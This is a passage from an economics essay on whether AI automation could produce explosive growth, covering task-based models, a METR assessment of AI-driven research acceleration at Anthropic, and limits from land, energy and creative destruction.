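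Weak links are temporary if full automation has a finite requirement. Tasks are complements in both models, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.67 in the compute-centric model and 0.61 in GATE, so the remaining human tasks hold back growth until machines can do them all. After that, the elasticity no longer matters and the capability condition no longer applies. In AI research, the efficiency condition still applies, along with any limits that experiments impose.

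Automation can still proceed quickly with an endless Pareto tail. At Tadepalli's central values, and if hardware keeps growing at its past rate, every tenfold reduction in the human share takes about eleven months. The two assumptions therefore give very different results only if the last tasks are much harder than expected from the trend, and then the finite requirement could be so large that it is of little use for predicting dates.

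### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looking for signs that AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

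The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

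Taken literally, these figures mean that AI assistance raises the pace of progress from about 1.2 to 1.9 times its earlier rate, or by a factor of 1.6. This speed-up is possible with people still doing most of the work. With σ at 0.61 and λ at one, machines would have to do at least 17 per cent of research tasks, and more if compute were scarce or λ lower.

METR's estimate is mainly evidence about the growth of capability in Tadepalli's model, which was already the less doubtful of the two conditions. Benchmark scores measure the best models' performance regardless of cost, while the condition in doubt concerns how fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling. Doubling the index's growth rate also doesn't double the capability ratio. If AI assistance caused the faster progress, it also raised research input, which is in the ratio's denominator.

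Anthropic's chips and staff were also growing throughout, so the episode cannot show whether progress would keep accelerating if that growth stopped. More help from AI could raise the rate of progress once, after which the rate might stay level or fall back as ideas get harder to find. Acceleration would be self-sustaining only if the rate kept rising with no growth in chips or staff. Anthropic required METR to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers, so outsiders cannot check how strongly the data favour one interpretation over another. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models Anthropic had by mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

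### Feedback through chips and the rest of the economy

If chips limit a software explosion, AI could also help to design and pay for more of them. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model this wider feedback loop in a 2026 paper, which they summarise in World Commerce Review. In their model, AI workers do some of the tasks in every sector. They improve algorithms, design better chips and produce goods, and the economy invests part of the extra output in chips that run more AI workers.

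Growth explodes if a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. In the simplest version of the model, whether this happens depends on labour's share of income, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each technology sector, and the share of tasks automated in each sector. The model's several feedback loops help explain why its threshold, 13 per cent of tasks, is much lower than earlier thresholds for a single stock of ideas. Automating hardware research has an especially large effect because returns to that research have diminished slowly. Automating one hardware research task does about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one task in final goods production.

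The 13 per cent figure assumes an elasticity of one between tasks, which rules out weak links. Davidson and his co-authors consider weak links important, but they also show that fast enough automation can offset the dampening described earlier, so that explosive growth is still possible. In the task model used here, AI workers keep a constant share of income, and the loop keeps its strength, if b is close to one and

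θ = (1 − σ) × (growth rate of AI workers)

where θ is again the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the number of AI workers doubles every year. Machines must then take over about 29 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Tadepalli's central estimate for AI research is well above this. Jones and Tonetti's estimate for American private business since 1950, 1.7 per cent a year, is far below it. Bottlenecks could therefore be no obstacle inside AI laboratories and still hold back the economy around them.

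In one example of the combined loop, the four economists calculate that output could reach infinity within six years if machines did all software research and a small fraction of the work in other sectors. This calculation does not include bottlenecks.

### From machine intelligence to output

A software explosion makes thinking abundant, but growth in output also depends on physical work. In the last of their four examples of a singularity, Aghion, Jones and Jones divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones. Let I be productivity at cognitive tasks and P productivity at physical tasks. A self-improving AI follows the one-variable equation

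dI/dt = I^(1 + ε)

and its intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date if ε is positive.

Intelligence can raise output directly by making cognitive tasks more productive. If physical tasks were inessential, this would be enough to produce a singularity in output. Aghion and his co-authors think it uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential. In that case, the direct effect may be modest, as in the earlier calculation of the gain from infinitely productive cognitive work.

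The indirect route is through research. A superintelligent AI might find ways to improve physical work as well, by designing better robots, materials or building methods. Aghion and his co-authors write this as

dP/dt = I^χ · F(K, L)

and conclude that productivity at physical tasks also explodes whenever χ is positive. (The letters I, P and χ replace theirs.) That conclusion is too strong. If capital and labour are constant, P reaches infinity only if χ is at least as large as ε. Otherwise the explosion in intelligence is over too quickly for its effects on physical work to add up to an infinite improvement.

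For example, suppose ε is one and I, P and F(K, L) all start at one. Intelligence becomes infinite after one period. With χ at one-half, P has only tripled by then. With χ at one, P also becomes infinite, but it has grown only about fifteenfold by the time intelligence has grown a millionfold. These figures assume that physical improvements never get harder to find. If their difficulty matched the economy-wide value of 3, P would rise to about 1.9 instead of 3 with χ at one-half.

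Capital can change this result if better designs let machines do all the physical work as well. Every task is then automated, and output explodes for the reasons given earlier, however hard ideas are to find. If people keep some of the physical tasks, those tasks, which software cannot do without a robot, remain weak links in the economy.

The equation for P also assumes that intelligence can make up for a shortage of every other research input. Finding out whether an idea works may still require growing a crop, running a clinical trial or building a prototype reactor. If such tests are essential, the number that people and machines can carry out limits research on physical tasks, just as scarce compute for experiments limits AI research. An infinitely intelligent researcher would choose the tests better, but technology would still improve at a finite rate.

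## Whether complete automation is a meaningful limit

If machines could also grow the crops, run the trials and build the prototypes, no step of research would need a human. Much of the theory of explosive growth depends on whether an economy can automate every line of work this completely. Economists have two arguments that it can, one based on what machines could do and the other on what they would cost.

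### A finite set of abilities

Trammell and Korinek assume that people have a finite set of cognitive and physical capabilities. Any task a person can do, including one nobody has thought of yet, uses some combination of them. A machine that replicated all these capabilities could therefore do every human task.

If the argument is right, the number of tasks doesn't matter. Ten capabilities can be combined in 1,023 ways, and a machine that has all ten and can combine them freely can do any task that one of those combinations allows. But the machine does have to combine them, because a vision system, a language model and a robot arm can each replicate part of an electrician's work without together being able to do the whole job.

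The argument also does not imply a date for full automation. Trammell and Korinek warn that people who extrapolate from official catalogues of occupational tasks may greatly underestimate how far away it is, because the catalogues omit the new and often more complex tasks that keep appearing. And a machine that can do all human work might cost far more than the people it would replace.

### Rising wages

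Trammell and Korinek credit Robin Hanson and Hiroaki Sasaki with the reply to the objection that complete automation may cost too much. If someone can build machines that can replace human labor at some price, rising wages eventually make them worth buying, even if the machines never improve.

In their version, production needs equipment and workers, and a worker can be a person or a robot. Let p be the price of a robot that replaces one person, and let α be equipment's share of income. One more unit of capital earns α·Y/K as equipment. Spent on robots, it buys 1/p of a worker and earns (1 − α)·Y/(p·L). Robots are therefore worth building once

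K/L > p · α/(1 − α)

If α is one-third, capital per worker has to exceed half the price of a robot. Suppose a robot costs 50 times as much as the capital a typical worker uses today. Capital per worker must then grow 25-fold, which takes about 160 years at 2 per cent a year. If robots also become 3 per cent cheaper every year, capital per worker reaches the threshold in about 65 years. After that, people and robots are interchangeable at the margin and capital can drive growth by itself.

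In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers take over one job after another as they become cheaper relative to people, and the model has no single date when machine intelligence is invented.

This reasoning is most persuasive for weak links, the human tasks that hold down total output. As everything else grows more plentiful, the people who do these tasks become more valuable, and their wages rise until even a very expensive machine is competitive. A task whose wage never rises could stay human forever, but then a shortage of people to do it does not limit growth.

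The premise most open to doubt is that the price of a robot stays bounded. If building robots takes human labour that nothing can replace, their price rises with wages. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, address this with a self-replication condition, which requires that robot producers find it worthwhile to use no human labour once capital is cheap enough relative to the cost of tasks. The price of robots then follows the price of capital, and accumulation can free the economy from its fixed supply of labour. Cobb–Douglas production always satisfies the condition, but other technologies need not.

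Machines that can do every task at a reasonable cost may still never do every task. Ikeshita, Uchida and Nakamura (2023), in *Automation and Economic Growth in a Task-based Neoclassical Growth Model*, let any firm use either capital or labour for any task. In the simplest case, one unit of either does one unit of any task. Firms switch tasks to capital until the two cost the same, so output is K + L and the automated share is

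b = K/(K + L)

With nine machines per worker, b is 90 per cent, and with 999 it is 99.9 per cent. Because b never reaches one, this is asymptotic automation. Yet output becomes proportional to capital, as in the AK model, and keeps growing without any technological progress. People still do a few tasks because their labour costs no more than machines, but machines could take over those tasks at once if everyone stopped working. This growth requires that machines *could* do every task at a bounded cost, which is a weaker condition than b = 1.

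### New tasks

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of task creation, b need not keep rising. As Ikeshita and colleagues describe it, production always uses a range of tasks of the same total size, so when somebody invents a more complex task, the simplest one drops out. People do new tasks at first and machines do the oldest ones, so each invention raises the human share.

Suppose machines take over a fraction θ of human tasks every year, and new human tasks, amounting to a share v of all tasks, replace automated ones. The human share then changes by

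d(1 − b)/dt = v − θ·(1 − b)

and settles at v/θ. If v is 1 per cent and θ is 2 per cent, people end up with half of all tasks. If θ rises to 20 per cent, they end up with 5 per cent. In neither case does automation become complete, or even approach completion.

This view has some historical support. Trammell and Korinek cite work by David Autor and colleagues showing that new occupations, from web development to data science, have partly made up for the jobs that automation eliminated. But past machines lacked most human capabilities, so people had an advantage at nearly anything new. A machine with every human capability could do a new task as soon as somebody invented it, so v in the equation would be zero however inventive people were.

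Ray and Mookherjee also object that Acemoglu and Restrepo allow technical progress to expand only what human labour can do, which makes people's advantage an assumption of the model rather than a result. When Ray and Mookherjee let inventors improve people, robots and other machines with equal ease, capital accumulation prevents progress from favouring people, and labour's share of income still falls to zero.

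It is also unclear how many tasks are really new. Trammell and Korinek suggest that most white-collar professions could be seen as specialised descendants of "scribe" or "philosopher". Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and treat inventions as new procedures for them. Tilling the soil, for example, is the same task whether a farmer does it by hand or with a tractor.

They have a theoretical reason for this. When σ is below one, an additional task can easily reduce output, because it is one more thing that somebody has to do. A new task is worth having only if it makes other tasks quicker or unnecessary, or leads to a better product. A model with a single kind of output and strong complementarity has no simple way to include these benefits.

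### Services people want from people

Some buyers care who provides a service, and being human is not a capability that a machine can replicate. Trammell and Korinek report Korinek's conjecture about where demand for people might survive full automation:

- care that involves authentic human connection, such as childcare
- sports and the arts, where it matters that the performer is human
- religious services
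- human oversight of AI, with people as the final judges of what it should value

Laws could also reserve work for people, as in Korinek and Suh's scenario with protected tasks.

Hanson calculates how such work would affect growth. In his example, the human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology improves by 1 per cent a year and the price of computers halves every two years. Human labour starts with a weight of 0.25 in production, and machines then take over some or all of that weight.

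| Weight of work only people can do | Annual growth | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (no machine intelligence) | 4.3% | 16 years |
| 0.10 | 21% | 39 months |
| 0.05 | 31% | 27 months |
| 0 | 45% | 18 months |

In Hanson's model, work that only humans can do slows growth but does not prevent a large acceleration. This result depends on his Cobb–Douglas production function. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) were well below one, the services that only humans provide would eventually limit growth.

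Even then, much depends on whether other production needs the service. People enjoy concerts, but factories and laboratories would carry on as before without them. Most items on Korinek's list are like this. Childcare is partly an exception today because it allows parents to work, but it would stop being an input to production once production no longer needed the parents.

Scarce services of this kind can limit how much better off people become, even as capital and ideas explode. If people value human services and machine-made goods equally and σ between them is one-half, unlimited goods can at most double the value of their consumption, as in the two-task example where output could not pass 2. GDP could still grow rapidly because it includes investment. If 80 per cent of spending went on human services that never grew and 20 per cent on machines whose output grew by 50 per cent a year, measured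 GDP would grow by 10 per cent a year. People might then question saving so much, which could slow accumulation.

Human oversight is different because it can be an essential input. If every new reactor design or drug needs a person's approval, approvals become a weak link in research and production. Laws that reserve tasks for people differ in the same way. Allowing only people to conduct weddings has little effect on growth, but a similar rule for certifying factories could eventually limit the whole economy.

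Overseers could respond by approving larger projects or by checking only a sample. Governments would also face growing pressure to relax such rules, because the rules would reduce output by a larger amount every year. Trammell and Korinek expect that permanently steering technology to preserve labour's role would be very inefficient and therefore difficult. But people who thought human control was worth the lost output might keep it anyway, and economic theory alone cannot determine how much output they would be willing to give up.

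If demand for people survives only outside production, spending on labour could persist but shrink to a tiny share of the economy, as spending on horses has. Trammell and Korinek point out that real spending on horses and sailing boats has fluctuated since engines replaced them but has not approached zero.

### An endless list of goods

Ray and Mookherjee's model has a countably infinite number of consumption goods, and machines can do every task in every sector. As capital accumulates, machines become cheaper relative to people, and automation eventually reaches any given sector that expands with the economy. But if people are productive enough relative to robots in some occupations, there are always some sectors that have not yet been automated.

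Displaced workers can keep moving to those sectors, and wages can rise without limit. But labour's share of income still falls to zero unless people spend a growing share of their income on what human occupations produce.

An endless list of goods doesn't prevent this. The shares of spending must add up to one, so most goods have very small shares. Suppose people spend half their money on good 1, a quarter on good 2, an eighth on good 3 and so on. Once machines make the first 20 goods, infinitely many goods still need people to make them, but together those goods account for less than one-millionth of spending.

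The unautomated sectors also do not stop growth, because they make only consumer goods. Only three sectors in the model produce output that other sectors use: machines, robot services and education. Growth requires full automation of robot production, which the unautomated sectors cannot prevent, even though the list of consumer goods is endless.

### How to count tasks

Whether b approaches one or reaches it depends partly on how a model counts tasks. If there are n equally weighted tasks, each done either by people or by machines, b can only be a multiple of 1/n, so it cannot keep approaching one forever. Either machines take over the last task and b reaches one, or people keep that task and b never rises above 1 − 1/n.

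A smooth path of the automated share towards one can still be a good approximation for a long time. If people start with all n tasks and machines take over a constant fraction θ of those remaining each year, one task is left after ln(n)/θ years. The last column of the table below shows how much output can grow, compared with an economy without machines, if people keep that task forever.

| Number of tasks | Years until one is left, θ = 1% | Years until one is left, θ = 20% | Largest gain in output, σ = 0.5 |
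|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 461 | 23 | 10,000-fold |
| 1,000 | 691 | 35 | 1 million-fold |
| 1 million | 1,382 | 69 | 1 trillion-fold |

At the slower rate, the smooth path could remain a good approximation for centuries even though the number of tasks is finite, but at the faster rate it could fail within a generation.

The value of n depends on how someone draws up the list of tasks, so these gains should not be read as facts about the world. If nine of ten tasks are automated, b is 90 per cent. If an economist then splits each automated task into ten steps, leaves the human task whole and gives every entry equal weight, b becomes 90/91, or 98.9 per cent. The ceiling at σ = 0.5 rises from 100 to 8,281, although nothing has changed in any workplace. To avoid this, the economist would have to divide each task's original weight among its steps. Splitting a human task matters only if machines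 can then do some of its parts.

People and machines may also share a task indefinitely. Ray and Mookherjee give an example in which robots alone can do a task but the first small amount of human help is always extremely productive. In one version, with h units of human work and r units of robot work, the amount done is

r + h + √(r·h)

Firms then always employ somebody, whatever the wage. When human work costs ten times as much per unit as robot work, people receive about 3 per cent of the spending on the task, and at a hundred times as much, they receive about 0.25 per cent. In this economy, b stays at zero forever if it counts only the tasks that machines do alone, but approaches one if it measures machines' share of the costs.

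Most growth models represent tasks as a continuum from 0 to 1 instead of a whole number of tasks. The human share can then shrink forever without reaching zero, because there is always a smaller interval. But in a continuum, a single task has no effect on output. Output depends on an integral over all tasks, and an integral stays the same when the values change only on a set of measure zero, such as a single point or any list of points that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A continuum model can therefore have b equal to one, and grow as if automation were complete, while people still do infinitely many individual tasks.

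This result is odd for a weak link, because one impassable point on a real road stops all traffic, while a single point in the integral adds nothing to the travel time. Jones and Tonetti state that total output cannot exceed the output of the weakest task, but they acknowledge in a footnote that this strictly requires a discrete number of tasks. If one particular human step is indispensable and cannot be sped up, a finite list of tasks is the better representation. If work can always be divided further and people can concentrate on whatever remains, a continuum is the better approximation.

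Over any limited period, it may not matter much whether automation is complete or only nearly so. In the task model with σ at 0.5, if people still do 1 per cent of tasks, their labour becomes the main limit on output only when capital per worker passes about 10,000 units. If they do 0.01 per cent, the threshold is about 100 million. An economy that starts with 1,000 units per worker and accumulates capital at 15 per cent a year would take about 77 years to reach that higher threshold. Until then, it would grow much as if people had no tasks left.

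### Looking for signs in economic data

Nobody can observe b directly, so economists have looked for the consequences of extreme automation. Using American data to about 2015, Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six tests based on the model mentioned earlier, in which capital easily replaces labour. In an illustrative simulation, σ between capital and labour is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year. Growth becomes extraordinarily fast after about 70 years, and capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent.

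The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now publishes a regularly updated successor, *Tracking the economic singularity*, which keeps only three of the tests. The last column gives its July 2026 readings.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Reading in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous | Dropped: hard to estimate regularly |
| Productivity growth rising | No | Neutral |
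| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital–output ratio rising ever faster | No | Dropped: direction unclear |
| Information capital's share of capital rising | Yes, slowly | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Rapid productivity growth that statistics miss | No | Dropped: no regular data |

Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive results. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. That share had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Trammell and Korinek mention work in progress that extends the analysis to 2025 and reaches the same conclusion.

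The capital–output ratio shows how hard it is to choose a good test. Nordhaus expected it to rise because better computers count as more capital. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects it to fall eventually because output per unit of capital keeps rising when machines drive growth. In the AK model, the ratio is 1/A, which falls as technology improves. The ratio's direction depends on whether statisticians record a better machine as more capital or as higher productivity.

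In July, two of the tracker's 12 indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The laboratory saw no decisive evidence. An indicator counts as "strong" if it is in the top 5 per cent of what its past behaviour would predict if its trend had stopped in 2010. A slow, steady rise can therefore count as strong without any recent break. Both strong readings, for capital's share of income and for software and research in the capital stock, continue old upward trends. If the indicators were independent and nothing had changed, two or three of the 12 would still be expected to give mild or strong evidence by chance.

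Productivity is the most disputed of the signs. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford laboratory, thinks American productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from earlier investment in AI (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). But research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco puts underlying gains close to zero once the effects of heavy investment are removed (The Nightly, *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*). The Stanford laboratory's own tracker showed no break in productivity growth in July. Michael Spence, another Nobel laureate, doubts that the statistics would show much in any case (Khanna 2026, *Now you see it, now you don't*).

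Even accurate statistics might not show how close automation is to completion. Nordhaus tests for a gradual rise in capital's importance, which happens when σ is above one. With σ at 0.5, on the steady path calculated for asymptotic automation, output grows by 2 per cent a year and capital earns about a third of income even when people do less than 1 per cent of tasks. Every sign in the table that depends on growth or income shares would look normal. Jones and Tonetti's three futures present the same problem, because they stay indistinguishable for about 75 years.

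There is more warning if an explosion is already under way. On the earlier example path, which reaches a singularity after 100 years, growth passes Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent a year with 10 years left. The warning is much shorter if the economy moves onto such a path suddenly, for instance because AI systems become able to do all research. Trammell and Korinek observe that, under theories of a research-led singularity, conventional economic data would show little advance warning, so the lack of visible effects today cannot refute those theories.

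The economy can change dramatically while automation is far from complete. In the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15 per cent a year and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Several of Nordhaus's tests would turn strongly positive, although people would still do more than half of today's cognitive work and nearly all physical work.

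Two of the Stanford indicators are meant to be forward-looking, and one of them is the real interest rate. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so they demand a higher return. With impatience at 2 per cent a year and η at 2, the saving rule used earlier implies an interest rate of 6 per cent when people expect their consumption to grow by 2 per cent a year, and 22 per cent when they expect 10 per cent. Real rates in July 2026 were somewhat high by past standards but not exceptional. Interest rates can at most reflect what savers believe, and savers who expect explosive growth but fear losing their income might save more.

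The other follows each dollar spent on a product down its supply chain and adds up how much goes to owners of capital and how much to workers. If capital's share reached 100 per cent for the machines that make machines, those machines could reproduce without human labour, which is close to Ray and Mookherjee's self-replication condition. For electronics, capital's share was flat or slightly falling.

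## What could limit growth after complete automation

Even if machines perform every task in goods production and research, so that b equals one, explosive growth also requires an endless supply of useful ideas and production that uses no inputs other than machines. Either condition could fail, and innovation could also become unprofitable. With some of these failures, growth would still be far faster than any country has experienced.

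### Useful ideas running out

Aghion, Jones and Jones compare research to fishing for ideas in a pond. AI may be better at finding ideas, but it does not increase the number available to find. If that number is finite, the economy eventually returns to the AK model with a constant A.

Output would still grow, by 5 per cent a year in the earlier example with A at 0.5. If ideas raised A tenfold before running out, growth would settle at 95 per cent a year.

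Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate what growth without new ideas would require. They call growth explosive if world output rises by at least 30 per cent in a year. In their model, the economy invests in AI workers as well as ordinary capital, and growth passes 30 per cent if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20 per cent, the limit is about $15,000. At 2023 prices, this was roughly the cost of enough hardware to match the central estimate of the human brain's computing power. If the brain needs ten times as much, hardware would first have to become ten times cheaper, which would take about eight years at the rate of decline they report. The calculation also leaves out robots. An industrial welding robot costs about $100,000, and making robots much cheaper would probably take new ideas.

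### Research that cannot run in parallel

Even an endless supply of ideas might arrive at a limited speed, because some experiments have to follow one another. Suppose ideas can never grow by more than 4 per cent a year, and that growth is

4% × R/(R + 1)

where R is research input and equals one today. Ideas then grow by 2 per cent a year now, by 3.6 per cent with ten times as much research, and by just under 4 per cent with a thousand times as much. With goods production automated too, the explosion is then Type I.

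Better technology might raise this ceiling. Trammell and Korinek write the ceiling as a function of A and say its shape is a matter for speculation. The shape probably differs between fields. A faster computer can finish a simulation sooner, but observing a drug's side effects over five years takes five years, unless a simulation becomes good enough to replace the trial.

### Essential processes near physical limits

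Progress can also be much slower in some essential processes than in others. Aghion and his co-authors compare computers with power plants. The fastest computer of 2016 did about 10^11 times as many operations per second as Colossus, the British code-breaking machine of 1943. Power plants have improved only modestly, and Carnot's theorem limits the share of heat an engine can turn into work. A plant that converts 40 per cent of its heat would be only 2.5 times as efficient if it converted all of it, which Carnot's theorem rules out.

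With σ below one, a process like this can be a weak link even when no person is involved. But the economy can still build more power plants. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at half of all tasks and never improve at the other half. With σ at 0.5, moving all the machines to the second half makes A four times as large, as in the road example. If A was 0.5, it becomes 2, and growth rises from 5 to 35 per cent a year and stays there. Physical limits on efficiency then lead to steady, very fast growth instead of a singularity, as long as nothing prevents people or machines from building more.

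### Land and energy

More power plants need sites and fuel or sunlight, and machines cannot produce more of these simply by multiplying. Call all such resources land, write W for their fixed supply, and suppose that they earn 5 per cent of income. With machines doing all the work, a Cobb–Douglas economy produces

Y = A · K^0.95 · W^0.05

To find its growth rate, add up the growth rates of the three parts, each multiplied by its exponent. Land does not grow, so

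growth rate of Y = g_A + 0.95 × (growth rate of K)

where g_A is the growth rate of technology. With a constant saving rate, capital and output eventually grow at the same rate, g. Then g = g_A + 0.95·g, which gives

g = g_A/0.05 = 20·g_A

If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, output eventually grows by 20 per cent a year. The factor of 20 is the multiplier from Zeira's model, with capital's share at 95 per cent instead of today's level of about a third. Land prevents the Type I explosion that would otherwise occur and puts an upper limit on growth, because each additional machine has slightly less land to work with.

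Annual growth takes a long time to reach 20 per cent. The next table again uses a saving rate of 20 per cent, wear of 5 per cent and an initial output of half a unit per machine. Technology improves by 1 per cent a year.

| Year | Growth without land | Growth with a 5% land share | Output with a 5% land share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 5.8% | 1 |
| 50 | 12.5% | 9.4% | 44 |
| 100 | 23.2% | 12.9% | 12,000 |
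| 200 | 69.9% | 17.4% | 59 billion |

It is hard to believe that the same land could support 59 billion times as much output, so the formula must fail before year 200. Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in proportion to output, this economy would need all that sunlight after about 93 years, when growth was still only 12 per cent. Expanding into space would help for a while, but beyond the solar system the accessible volume grows at most with the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually exceeds.

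There is still room for a long period of rapid growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold, and that buildings and cities cover only 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Output growing at 30 per cent a year could increase a hundredfold in under 18 years.

A land share of 5 per cent would not even prevent a singularity if machines also did all the research. By the earlier condition on γ, growth explodes as long as land's share is below λ/(1 − φ), or about one third at the economy-wide estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu express the same threshold in terms of returns to scale, with growth exploding if doubling all the inputs that people can accumulate raises output by at least 60 per cent. Trammell and Korinek also cite a historical precedent from a model by Michael Kremer, in which land was scarce throughout the preindustrial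 past but growth accelerated because a richer world supported more people, who had more ideas.

These results rely on Cobb–Douglas production, in which enough machinery can make up for any shortage of land. If machines and resources are strict complements, output eventually follows the effective supply of resources:

Y ≈ Z·W

Z measures how efficiently the economy uses each unit of W. Output then grows only as fast as Z, so technology that improves by 1 per cent a year supports 1 per cent growth instead of 20. Research input also depends on Z·W, as it did on A·L when machines did only the research. Growth can therefore explode only if λ is larger than 1 − φ. At the economy-wide estimate, growth would fall towards zero even if machines did everything.

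The weak-link formula gives how far output can rise before resources limit it. If resources earn 5 per cent of income and σ between resources and machines is 0.5, unlimited machinery can raise output 20-fold. If σ is 0.3, the gain is only 3.6-fold. Growth could be explosive up to that limit, since a 20-fold rise takes less than 12 years at 30 per cent a year. It could continue beyond the limit only if people brought more resources into use or used them more efficiently.

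Trammell and Korinek think a hard resource constraint is unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because resources earn less than 5 per cent of income and their share is not rising appreciably. But this evidence comes from an economy in which labour was scarce. Once machines replace labour, resources might become the scarce input, and their share could rise quickly.

### Creative destruction

Innovation can also slow down because it stops paying. An innovator earns profits only until someone sells something better. Suppose a new product earns $10 million a year, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and rivals replace products x times a year on average. The product is then worth

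$10 million/(0.05 + x)

Suppose a new product earns $10 million a year until a better one replaces it, and firms discount future profits at 5% a year. The product is worth $100 million if replacement takes 20 years on average, $9.5 million if it takes a year, and about $0.8 million if it takes a month. If developing a product costs $5 million, firms stop entering the market once replacement happens about twice a year, however many automated researchers they could employ. Trammell and Korinek point out that this is why some established growth models use only capital in research but don't predict a growth explosion.

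The limit depends on what research costs compared with what it earns. If automation halved the development cost, replacement would happen about four times a year. Governments could also pay for research that firms no longer found profitable.

In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues argue that very capable AI could stop growth. In their model, a new general technology arrives first, and human researchers then develop a product that uses it. Aghion and colleagues conclude that if AI makes the first step instantaneous, people give up research because innovators lose their markets too soon.

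Their equations do not imply this. A new general technology does not displace the existing firm until somebody completes the second step. If everyone gave up research, the next innovator would never face a rival, so research would be highly profitable. If the first step is instantaneous, the equations reduce to the ordinary model of creative destruction, in which research and growth continue.

Suppose each innovation raises productivity by 20 per cent, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and output is proportional to the square root of production labour. Suppose also that the whole workforce would take five years on average to complete a second step. If the average wait for a new general technology falls from 20 years to zero, the share of workers in research during the second step falls from 85 to 43 per cent, but growth rises from 0.7 to 1.6 per cent a year. Aghion and his co-authors add that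 growth can become explosive again if machines also do the second step, as they would under complete automation.

### Growth tied to computing power

Models can also produce rapid but finite growth by assuming that the supply of machines grows independently of the rest of the economy. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) studies an economy in which AGI can do any kind of work given enough computing power. It distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from accessory work, such as crafts or fine dining, which growth does not need. In this economy, compute eventually does all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some accessory work.

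Output then grows at the same rate as compute. If compute also does the research, and λ is one,

growth rate of output = (growth rate of compute) × (1 + 1/(1 − φ))

If idea difficulty is 3, compute growth of 30 per cent a year produces 10 per cent growth in ideas and 40 per cent growth in output. This growth can continue even if the population shrinks. If people do not discount the future, Restrepo's rule allocates a quarter of compute to research.

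Restrepo's model has no singularity because it assumes that compute grows at a fixed exponential rate, regardless of output. If the economy instead invested a constant share of its output in compute, the equations would be those of the fully automated economy, and output would reach infinity at a finite date. Restrepo acknowledges that an explosion in output would require an explosion in compute. The model does not explain what would keep compute growth steady, though slow construction of chip factories could be one reason. The ultimate limit on compute may be distant. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's compute could rise from about 10^21 to 10^54 operations per second, which would take 110 years if it doubled every year.

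Land would also affect wages. Restrepo shows that total wages end up higher than before AGI, because some people could otherwise leave and set up an economy without AGI. This argument fails if people and machines need the same finite resource. In Trammell and Korinek's model with land, wages can fall towards zero as machines multiply.

### How strong the objections are

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth. They judge it unlikely that regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, problems controlling AI or faulty statistics would prevent it, and very unlikely that unexpectedly difficult research would. They give about an even chance to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century.

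They use history to estimate the chance that scarce inputs would limit growth. Growth accelerated about thirtyfold after farming began, until slower population growth became a bottleneck. From this they derive a 40 per cent chance that a new bottleneck would appear before growth accelerated another tenfold. They then lower the figure because land and energy use could expand. A single past bottleneck is weak evidence either way. Ekerdt and Wu's later correction for researchers' ability weakens the scarce-inputs objection. It raises λ/(1 − φ) from about 1/3 to 3/5, so growth could keep accelerating until resources earned 60 per cent of income.

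The objection about controlling AI looks stronger than it did in the review. If nobody can trust AI systems without supervision, people will keep doing some tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which people keep a quarter of tasks and σ is one third, and output rises only eightfold. They call both values unfavourable, but Havranek and colleagues' corrected estimate of σ for capital and labour is even lower, at 0.3.

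Erdil and Besiroglu thought that 30 to 40 years was the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effects on growth and full automation. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since late 2025, which suggests a shorter gap for work done at a computer. This finding is not evidence about general-purpose robots, which Erdil and Besiroglu name as a plausible cause of delay.

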